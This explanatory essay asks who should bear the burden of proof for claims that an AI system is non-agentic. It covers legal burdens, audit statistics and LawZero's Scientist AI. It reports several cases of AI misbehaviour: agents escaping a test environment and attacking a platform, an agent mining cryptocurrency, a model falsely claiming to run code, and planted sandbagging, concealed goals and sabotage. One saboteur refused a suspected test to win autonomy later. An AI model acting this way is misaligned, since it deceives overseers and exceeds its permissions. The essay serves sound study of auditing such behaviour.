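# Who should bear the burden of proof for claims that an AI system is non-agentic

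## What is being claimed, and what does it mean to bear the burden of proof?

People usually call an AI system an agent when it takes several steps in pursuit of a goal, such as booking a flight, repairing code or moving money. Some developers are trying to build capable systems that estimate what is true or likely without pursuing any goal. The most developed attempt is the Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. A *non-agentic claim* is a developer's claim that a system does not select its outputs in order to bring about outcomes.

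The claim matters for safety, because much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems pursuing goals that nobody wanted them to have, and it is starting to matter for law. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal registry of AI agents and require them to protect users' data and act in users' interests. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Warner's office described an agent as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and takes actions "in pursuit of a defined goal". Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported on the same day that its own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

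Suppose that a law of this kind passes, and a firm selling a forecasting model applies for an *exemption*, a release from duties that would otherwise apply. The firm says that its model takes a question and returns a probability, and that rules about agents should not apply because the model has no goals. A critic replies that training can put goals into a network without anyone intending it. The firm points to its tests, which found no goals. The critic asks for the tests' *sensitivity*, the probability that they find a goal when one is present, and the firm has no good estimate. But the critic cannot identify a goal in the model either. Neither side has further evidence, and the regulator still has to decide on the application.

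### Burdens, standards and presumptions

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses a dispute when there is no evidence or "the answer is simply too difficult to find", according to Black's Law Dictionary, which the New York Courts quote in *What is burden of proof?* The term covers two duties, which Prakken and Sartor distinguish in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*.

The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence for a question to be considered at all. The bar is low, and some authorities require only a "scintilla" of evidence. The forecasting firm would meet this burden by sending the regulator training records and test results. If it sent only a sales brochure, the regulator would not need to weigh the evidence.

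The *burden of persuasion* determines which party loses if the question is still undecided once all the evidence is in. Prakken and Sartor stress that a party can fail to meet this burden even if nobody has shown its statement to be false, since the decision-maker need only remain unconvinced that it is true. A regulator can therefore refuse the exemption without finding that the model has goals.

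The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. The evidence was balanced in *Schaffer v. Weast*, an American dispute over a disabled boy's schooling, and the parents won once the school bore the burden, according to Katen's case summary, *Schaffer v. Weast*. The Supreme Court then ruled that parents who bring such a challenge must bear the burden themselves. In the passage that JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005) reproduces, the Court started from the "ordinary default rule" that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims.

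Prakken and Sartor add a third notion, the tactical burden, which no law assigns. It falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped now. It moves to the critic when the firm produces its test results, and back to the firm when the critic attacks the tests. This can happen repeatedly while the burden of persuasion stays where it was. In public arguments about AI, "the burden has shifted" often means only that the tactical burden has moved.

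The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of persuasion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) is useful here because it also concerned an exemption. A food distributor had not paid its sales representatives overtime, and argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. Everyone agreed that the employer had to prove this. The trial court required "clear and convincing" evidence, and the employer lost. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, meaning that the exemption need only be more likely than not to apply. The employees had objected that employers control much of the relevant evidence, which is also true of AI developers. The Court answered that employers control most of the evidence in discrimination cases too, and the ordinary standard applies there. But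 the overtime statute set no standard of proof, and the ruling left legislatures free to set a higher one.

Suppose the regulator ends up 60 per cent confident that the forecasting model has no goals. With that same level of confidence, the firm gets its exemption if it must persuade on a preponderance of the evidence, but presumably not if it must persuade by clear and convincing evidence. If the critic must instead show on a preponderance that the model does have goals, the critic fails and the firm gets its exemption.

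A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that holds by default until someone produces enough evidence against it. Under Warner's draft, certification in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption that a provider complies with its core duties, though not, as Biometric Update reported, an absolute safe harbour. Strictly, a presumption starts from an established fact, such as the certificate. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 301 Definitions* therefore exclude the "presumption" of innocence, which rests on no prior finding. They would exclude a rule that every AI system counts as agentic until shown otherwise for the same reason, though in ordinary usage both are presumptions.

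A law that says only that an AI system is "presumed agentic" might require developers to do little more than produce some evidence that it isn't. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption in a federal civil case requires the party it is directed against to produce evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start, unless a statute provides otherwise.

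### Goals, agents and predictors

Whether the firm's claim is right depends on what counts as an AI agent, and there is no settled legal definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a working definition from Singapore, under which agents usually plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, to achieve a goal the user has defined.

Safety researchers worry about goals that no user defined. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that emerges in training without the designers specifying it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts it with explicit agency, where engineers wrap a model in a loop that keeps it acting until a task is done, and anybody inspecting the system can see the loop. LawZero traces implicit agency to two stages of training. The model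 first learns to imitate human writing, and humans write with purposes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results and pushes it towards behaving like a coherent agent. If the law covers only systems that pursue a "defined" goal, a model with implicit agency may fall outside it. The forecasting firm could exploit that gap, perhaps in good faith, because its claim that the model is non-agentic would be true under the statute but false in the sense that worried the critic.

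LawZero's main real-world example is an incident that Alibaba researchers described in December 2025, in which one of the company's AI agents opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The system was designed as an agent, so the incident is evidence that agents acquire aims nobody gave them, but only indirect evidence about models trained purely to predict.

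A system can know a great deal about agents and still only make predictions, just as a criminologist can forecast burglaries without wanting any house burgled. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from choosing predictions in order to influence outcomes. This distinction holds even when the prediction itself has effects. Suppose a model is asked how likely a bank is to fail if the model's forecast becomes public, and the honest answer, allowing for the panic the forecast would cause, is 40 per cent. A *predictor*, a trained model whose only job is to estimate how probable statements are, returns 40. A model that returns 10 to prevent the panic is acting on the world, even if its aim is to prevent harm. Both models understand banks and depositors equally well, so their knowledge doesn't distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues argue formally that a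 certain way of training makes the second kind of model unlikely.

The overview that LawZero published in March 2026 breaks agency into parts. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, rest it on three properties:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
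- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads there. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and to reason with it.

Each comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

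The overview's smallest example of a goal involves a classifier that estimates the probability of a tumour from a scan. If its training rewards it only for matching the observed frequencies (log likelihood is the standard way), it has no preference in LawZero's sense. But if every tumour in the training data is counted twice, the best-scoring answer changes from the true probability *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so a scan with a 30 per cent chance of a tumour comes out at about 46 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues count this as a preference, although on their account the classifier still isn't much of an agent, since it has almost no affordances and little intelligence. Hardly anyone would call it an agent. "Has no goals at all" is therefore a much stronger claim than "is not much of an agent", and an applicant for an exemption should have to say which one it is making.

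*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the proposal, came closer to a yes-or-no test, under which an entity is agentic if it can make choices in all three senses. It also held that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of what the system has chosen to value. But showing that a model keeps no memory between queries is not enough to prove it non-agentic, because a preference fixed in the network's weights would persist without memory. Bengio and colleagues now treat statelessness only as a further mitigation.

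If agency is a matter of degree, someone has to choose where the rules begin to apply, and evidence about a particular model can't settle that choice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), observe that the field has no standard way to measure even autonomy, the freedom from outside direction that every definition of an agent includes. They warn that without gradations, regulators will hold very different systems to the same standards, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

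### The network, the scaffold and the product

When the firm says "our model has no goals", it could mean the trained network alone. LawZero's formal argument is also about the network alone. Bengio and colleagues limit it to the predictor and explicitly leave out the safety of agentic systems that people might build on top of it.

A network rarely runs alone, though. It usually sits inside a *scaffold*, ordinary code that calls the model, gives it tools or acts on its answers. Suppose a few lines of this code draft fifty versions of an email, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to make the recipient pay, and send the one with the highest probability. Even if every probability is accurate, the whole system is now selecting outputs to bring about a payment, which contradicts the claim that it is non-agentic. LawZero intends a safer version of this, in which any agency the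 system needs sits in code that auditors can read and the predictor checks proposed actions for harm.

The claim might also be about the whole product in use, including its permissions, its connected accounts and the people who act on what it tells them. Legislators seem to care most about this level. The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* applies to a "custodial user agent", which it defines by what the software is authorized to do for a user. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, similarly warns that platforms, which control what people see through recommendation algorithms, could use agents to control what people do.

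The proof required depends on whether the claim is about the network, the scaffold or the product. A claim about the network requires showing that billions of learned numbers do not encode a preference, and the developer holds most of the relevant records. A competent auditor can check a claim about the scaffold by reading its code. A claim about the product depends on its permissions and use, and those facts may be held by another company that bought access to the predictor and built a sales assistant around it. That company would need evidence about its own product, not just proof that the predictor is non-agentic.

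A product can also qualify for an exemption without anyone settling whether its network has goals. If all it can do is display a number to a trained analyst, a regulator may decide that it is safe enough whatever the weights contain. But the exemption then depends on how little the product can do, not on a lack of goals. It should lapse as soon as someone connects the system to an email account, which may well happen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that highly capable systems need not be agents, but expects economic and practical pressure to turn them into parts of autonomous systems.

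### Inquiry, debate and regulation

The meaning of "burden of proof" also depends on the setting. Researchers investigating whether the forecasting model has goals are deciding what to believe. They can hold a belief to whatever degree the evidence supports, suspend judgement, or run another experiment, and nobody has to lose. *On Reconsideration*, by the law firm Nutter, gives the example of King Solomon, who needed no burden of proof when two women claimed the same baby because he devised a test to find the truth. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a court, by contrast, relies on the parties to bring evidence instead of searching for it itself. The burden of proof divides that work between the parties, and a party that cannot persuade the court loses even if it is right.

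In a debate, the burden of proof determines who must answer whom. A firm may argue that its model has no goals because nobody has shown that it has any, while a critic argues that the model must be dangerous because nobody has shown that it has none. Both are arguing from ignorance, which philosophers class as a fallacy, and neither gets closer to the truth by insisting that the other prove its case first. Scholars of argumentation disagree about how far the law's rules for breaking such a deadlock apply to debates outside court, according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). One reason for caution is that a court has to decide a case, so it may rule against a side that fails to prove its claim, whereas a debate can continue.

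Regulation resembles the courtroom in this respect, with an added difficulty. While the regulator considers an application, the firm either is or isn't selling its model free of the agent rules, so any delay favours someone. Under a rule of *affirmative safety*, an activity may proceed only after its operator has shown that the risk is acceptable, often through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Under the opposite rule, the activity may proceed until someone shows that it is dangerous. Many regulators have an advantage over courts because they can order their own tests, but they must still decide what to allow in the meantime.

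A researcher can consistently think the forecasting model is probably free of goals, be willing to bet on that at four to one, and still hold that the firm owes the regulator proof before it gets its exemption. The demand for proof is about who should carry the risk that the researcher is wrong about the model. Someone else might suspect that the model does have goals and still think the state should have to prove it before restricting a product that has harmed no one.

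## Why is the absence of goals harder to show than their presence?

The critic can show that the forecasting model has a goal with one clear demonstration. For example, the critic might find that the model's probabilities are accurate except when an honest answer would lead the firm to replace it, and that they then shift in whichever direction keeps the model in use. The firm has to rule out such behavior on every question, in every language, after any length of conversation and in any circumstances in which customers will use the model. A hundred-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^470 forms, and although most are gibberish, the rest are still too many to check.

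The critic claims that the system pursues a goal in at least one case, and the firm claims that it never does. A single such case would prove the critic right, but a million cases without one would only make the firm's claim more likely, since the exception may be among the cases nobody tried.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe a model that illustrates both claims. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, sometimes reports having run code that it had no means of running. Their own test prompts did not reveal this, but another group's large automated search found prompts that trigger it. The same search found no prompt that made the model lash out at a user or recommend hard drugs. The search therefore shows that the model sometimes makes false claims about running code.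 It also makes it less likely that the model has the other two behaviours, but a longer search might still find them.

### Proving a negative

A negative can sometimes be proved. If a timetable lists every stop of the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle and Hatfield isn't there, the train doesn't stop at Hatfield. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use this example to show that such an inference depends on how complete the record is. They compare it with a staff picnic, where "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming" is weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation, and much stronger evidence if everyone has.

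An auditor can prove some negatives about an AI product by inspecting it. If the scaffold has no code for sending email and the machine it runs on has no network connection, the product can't send email, and the auditor doesn't need to test thousands of prompts to find out. This works because the auditor can read and understand all of the code. The auditor can also list every weight in the trained network, but nobody yet knows how to work out from billions of weights what the network will do with every input. A developer can still try to prove the absence of goals from the way it trained the network, as Bengio and colleagues do, but the proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold.

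Otherwise the firm has to rely on having searched and found nothing. "Nobody has found a goal, so there isn't one" is an argument from ignorance, but *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) finds nothing wrong with the form of such arguments. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed" is a good argument if the trials would probably have revealed a toxic effect. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad one, because we have no test that would reliably detect a ghost and little prior reason to think ghosts exist.

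Ordinary readers seem to give more weight to the reliability of an argument's source than to whether its conclusion is positive or negative. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 people to rate how convincing various arguments were, from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source scored about 2.4 points higher on average than those from an unreliable one, while arguments for a positive conclusion scored less than 0.3 points higher than those for a negative one.

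Before concluding that something is absent, it helps to check that the detector works. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper who can't smell any durian, a pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. The shopper then wonders whether their nose is at fault and sniffs a mandarin. If they can smell the mandarin, their failure to smell durian is much stronger evidence that the shop has none.

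### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It needs the probability *h* that the model has a hidden goal, as judged before the audit, the audit's sensitivity *n*, and its false-alarm rate *f*, the probability that it reports a goal in a model that has none. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has a goal is

*h*(1 − *n*) / [*h*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

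Suppose the regulator starts with a 30 per cent probability that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit's false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have a hidden goal. An audit with a sensitivity of 0.75 catches 225 of them and misses 75. It also raises false alarms on 35 of the other 700 and clears 665. So 75 of its 740 clean results, or about 10 per cent, are wrong. If the sensitivity is only 0.25, the audit misses 225 models with goals, and about a quarter of its clean results are wrong.

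| Sensitivity of the audit | Probability of a goal after a clean result | Probability of a goal after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 68% |

The regulator who relied on the weaker audit has paid for an investigation that lowered the estimated probability of the goal being present only from 30 per cent to 25. *Replication of null results* describes a standard measure of the strength of such evidence, the Bayes factor, which here is how many times more probable the result is if the goal is absent than if it is present. A factor close to 1 means the result is hardly any evidence either way. For a clean result, the factor is 3.8 with the stronger audit and about 1.3 with the weaker.

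A positive result from the stronger audit favours a goal by 15 to 1, so it is much more informative than a clean result from the same audit. This second asymmetry comes from the error rates. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one when the test beats chance and is better at clearing things that lack the property than at catching things that have it. If auditors could raise sensitivity to 0.95 and keep false alarms at 5 per cent, a clean result would count for as much as a positive one. Surveys that demonstrate a herd's freedom from disease use the same arithmetic.

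The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A critic who began at 60 per cent would end up at 28 per cent after a clean result from the stronger audit, roughly where the regulator started. The two could accept the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about the exemption. Whether even 10 per cent is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

The firm can make up for weak audits by commissioning more of them only if the audits fail independently. If they do, five clean results from audits with a sensitivity of 0.25 would lower the regulator's probability that the model has a goal to about 12 per cent, nearly as low as one strong audit would. But if the model skews its forecasts only when a bank is close to collapse, and no auditor asks about banks, all five audits will miss the goal for the same reason.

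A firm may prefer to count trials. By the *rule of three*, if a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. This is because a system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* trials in a row, which equals 0.05 when *p* is very nearly 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, but a model that answers a million questions a day could still fail about a thousand times daily.

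Even this bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the questions the model will meet in use. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave, for instance by leaving out obvious risks, only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten standard attacks, collecting 100 responses per attack from each model. These models showed the bad behaviour no more often than five control models without it. More trials of the same kind would have tightened the bound on how often the models misbehave under these attacks, but that rate is a poor guide to how they behave when nobody is checking.

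The bound also fails if the model can tell when it is being tested. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained several models to sabotage work at Anthropic, the AI company where they did the research. When one of these models received an unauthorised request, it wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing might build trust and win it more autonomy for sabotage later. It then refused. A tally of trials would count that refusal as good behaviour, even though the sabotage goal produced it.

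Failures are also hard to recognise in a predictor. If the forecasting model puts a bank's chance of collapse at 10 per cent and the bank survives, nobody can tell from that one case whether an honest forecast would have been 40 per cent. A record of 3,000 forecasts with no known failures may therefore mean only that nobody could have detected one.

### How often auditors find what researchers have hidden

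Researchers measure sensitivity by checking whether auditors can find something known to be there. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The best-known example is also the closest to the forecasting dispute, because the model had a real objective and not just an odd habit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the automated scorer that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

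With only one model and four teams, this game gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Three successes out of four is a rate of 0.75, but if every team had the same chance of success, the result is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a chance as low as about 0.25. A regulator therefore can't use the evidence from this game to choose a row of the table above.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers set an AI agent the same task. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when they ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had also used this task to develop it. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to the agent's success, and a regulator who could only put questions to the forecasting model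 would have neither.

A later result on a replica of Marks's model is more worrying for anyone who wants to certify the absence of goals. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a small add-on that gets a model to describe what its training has taught it. The replica had 52 planted behaviours, all serving the one objective. With the add-on it admitted to 16 of them, against 2 without, but it never stated that it was trying to score well with the reward model. An auditor with this tool could collect a long list of quirks and still miss the goal behind them. (The 16 quirks would at least have given the auditor a reason to keep looking.)

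*AuditBench* is the largest attempt so far to measure how well hidden behaviours can be detected. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

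Success rates varied widely around this average. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had the milder training against confession, the rate averaged 51.3 per cent across tools. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training, it fell to 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An audit's sensitivity therefore depends partly on how the model learned its behaviour, which is among the things nobody knows in a real case.

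Auditing scores are improving. Shenoy and colleagues reached 59 per cent on the same models, against 53 per cent for the next-best method they tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest revealed 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, though only on the models that had learned from written descriptions, which are the easier ones. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since overtaken, so its scores probably understate what auditors can do now.

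In another respect, *AuditBench* is too easy, because every model has a hidden behavior to find and the investigator gets ten guesses. A regulator also needs to know how often an audit reports a hidden behavior in a model that has none. Two auditing games that included such models had very different results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which auditors had to say which of five models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests to conceal their abilities. To mislead the auditors, an opposing team gave the models that weren't sandbagging distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identified the other three models as sandbagging. When the rules allowed them to retrain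 the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The introspection add-on later did somewhat better on the two sandbaggers, reporting sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of its responses. But it also did so in 15.8 per cent of responses from comparable models that weren't sandbagging, so one such report only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

Treutlein and colleagues had a better result: a human auditor working with an automated one identified all three saboteurs in under two hours and didn't accuse either of the two innocent models. The automated auditor alone found only one saboteur, because the incriminating transcripts got lost in summaries of some 2,100 conversations. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and the test covered only five models. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, catching three out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as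 37 per cent, and clearing two out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent.

To get around the problem of hidden triggers, Kane and colleagues retrain a small, randomly chosen part of a model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, and measure how readily the model takes it up. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere learns to show it everywhere much faster than one that doesn't. When they retrained 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, Qwen reached 64 per cent of the effect of full retraining for made-up code results, and none of it for anger or drug advice. The original search also failed to find anger or drug advice, and getting the same result from two quite different methods makes their absence more credible than either method could alone. The auditor no longer has to guess the trigger but still has to guess the behaviour, and Kane and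 colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

It is unclear how far these figures carry over to goals that nobody planted, and the error could go either way. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model. Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately trained to deceive may be harder to catch than one that learned to by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says only that results vary with the method of planting and that transfer to natural behaviour is uncertain, which seems right. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can also plant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient test will reveal.

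The forecasting firm has a more basic gap in its evidence, because these games used language models that chat or write code. A sensitivity figure for a predictor would have to come from games played on predictors, with the kind of goals the critic is worried about.

### Disputes over what counts as a goal

A critic who disputes the claim that a system has no goals has the easier job, because one clear demonstration of a goal would refute it. But people disagree about what would demonstrate a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching what a system does or by looking inside it.

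Rajcic and Søgaard's main example of a behavioural measure comes from MacDermott and colleagues, who count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard then consider a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. The measure handles this by giving a score of zero for any outcome the system can't affect. That is reasonable for mice but awkward for the forecasting model. If the model's answers affected nothing, it would score zero whatever its weights contained, and it might score quite differently once someone connected it to an email account.

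They also ask which goal the mouse has. It could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same run through the maze fits all three. The critic would face the same question about a shaded forecast. The model may be protecting its position or giving the answers that human raters preferred in training. This doesn't seem to defeat the critic's case, because an exemption for systems without goals fails if the model has any goal at all. But the firm could also answer that the shading is an ordinary calibration error and involves no goal. Many engineers would likewise call the tumour classifier's inflated probabilities a bug, although LawZero counts them as a preference.

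Measures that look inside the system avoid some of these puzzles, but they rely on a goal leaving a recognisable trace there. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals do this, because different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

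The classifiers' failure is less damaging than it sounds. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the fault may lie in the classifiers they used, although a second type failed in the same way. Raw weights are also a hard place to look, and the internal methods in the auditing games mostly read a network's activity while it processes a question. Taylor and colleagues' probes, which do this, correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms. The conceptual objections seem stronger than the experiment. Even so, Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the existing measures as practical heuristics, as long as people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would rather watch how systems behave over time in realistic simulations.

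*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a single score that a regulator could use. A system is rated from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence, and the average places it in one of five levels. Their example, a tool that drafts contracts with little supervision, scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest level. Taking one point off a single rating, perhaps by limiting the tool's memory, would lower the score to 2.8 and move the tool down a level. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has validated the test yet and warn that systems could game it. An applicant for an exemption would have a strong reason to seek a low score. The score also depends heavily on memory, planning and tools, most of which belong to the scaffold, so a bare predictor with a preference hidden in its weights would probably score very low.

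If measures of goal-directedness reflect the observer's assumptions, the critic's demonstration and the firm's clean audit are both open to challenge, and the audit can only rule out the kinds of goals it measured. The two sides could get further by agreeing in advance to test something narrower, such as whether the model's forecasts shift when its own answer will affect certain outcomes. They would need to list those outcomes rather than define them as the ones the model "prefers". One clear example would then count against the firm without an argument about the nature of goals. Researchers could also plant this behaviour in copies of the model to measure how often the audit catches it. The firm could then justifiably say that its model probably doesn't shift its forecasts in those ways, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has no goals.

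## What have the builders of a non-agentic predictor shown so far?

LawZero has published a mathematical argument for its design, but apparently no results from a working predictor. It tries to show that a network is unlikely to be dangerous based on how developers train it, rather than by searching it for hidden goals.

The Scientist AI began in 2025 as a proposal to train a network towards the *Bayesian posterior*. This is the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data and a broad starting view of how the world might work (the *prior*). Fornasiere and colleagues compare such a system to the laws of physics, which operate the same way no matter whom they affect.

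*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gave an early version of the safety argument. Suppose that only one move in 100 is good at each turn in the board game Go, and that winning takes about 100 good moves. Random play then wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio argued that predictors able to steer the world towards a difficult goal are similarly rare among all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But winning Go strategies are just as rare, and training routinely produces them when it rewards winning, so the argument also needs a way of training that never rewards steering.

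LawZero released the full version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, on 2 July 2026, and a later version is dated 14 July. In the paper, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the data, training and scaffold, and prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

### How the predictor would work

Before training begins, software sorts every record into facts and *communication acts*. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society has published the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data includes only the statement that the society made this claim, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

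The network then learns by explaining why people said what they said. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations in plain language, always including that the claim is true. The network must assign each explanation a probability, so it has to estimate whether the Earth is accelerating upwards even though nobody supplied the answer. A user can later ask about the Earth itself instead of what a person would say about it. Bengio and colleagues hope the network will learn to explain human motives, including deceit and self-preservation, without adopting them from the text. They state what this sorting must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it.

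The network's *loss* measures how far its answers are from the ideal posterior, and is zero only when the two match. Developers fix the training data in advance. They may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers lead to, so they may not even choose between two saved copies by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*. Developers can still add later events to the data for a future training run, as ordinary records.

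LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. He could make his prediction accurate by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts would have a similar incentive to make the world easier to predict. Under LawZero's rule, the network still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, because developers train it on questions about what would happen if a given forecast were released. But they score it on how closely it matches the posterior and give it no reward for a good outcome.

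Before releasing an answer, the scaffold applies a guardrail, using the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and how likely it is otherwise. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the code withholds the number. People choose which harms count and how much extra risk to accept.

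Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this guardrail selects outputs for the sake of outcomes. Bengio called it "a kind of agentic thing" in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. So a company that sold the predictor and guardrail together could call only the predictor non-agentic.

### The limit on dangerous predictors

The theorem is about danger, which is not quite the same as having goals. Designers name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a chosen factor compared with a system that never answers.

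Now imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the ideal posterior. At every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any one band before training, when the networks' weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share.

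The proof is short. If the dangerous share of every band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, then no band's share can exceed R_shell × C_bad. The trained predictor must be in one of the bands, so its probability of being dangerous can't exceed that product either. As an invented example, a starting share of one in a billion and a factor of 1,000 would give a probability of at most one in a million. With a factor of a billion, the upper limit would be one, which would rule nothing out. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on how small R_shell and C_bad are.

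Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe illness in many previously healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, so the guardrail must wrongly allow 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

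The builders warn that the one-in-100 figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The warning matters because errors in a network often have a common cause. A guardrail that has wrongly learned to treat flattery as harmless might pass all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If one predictor in 10,000 has learned it, the share of dangerous predictors is at least one in 10,000, rather than the one in 10^20,000 that independent errors would give.

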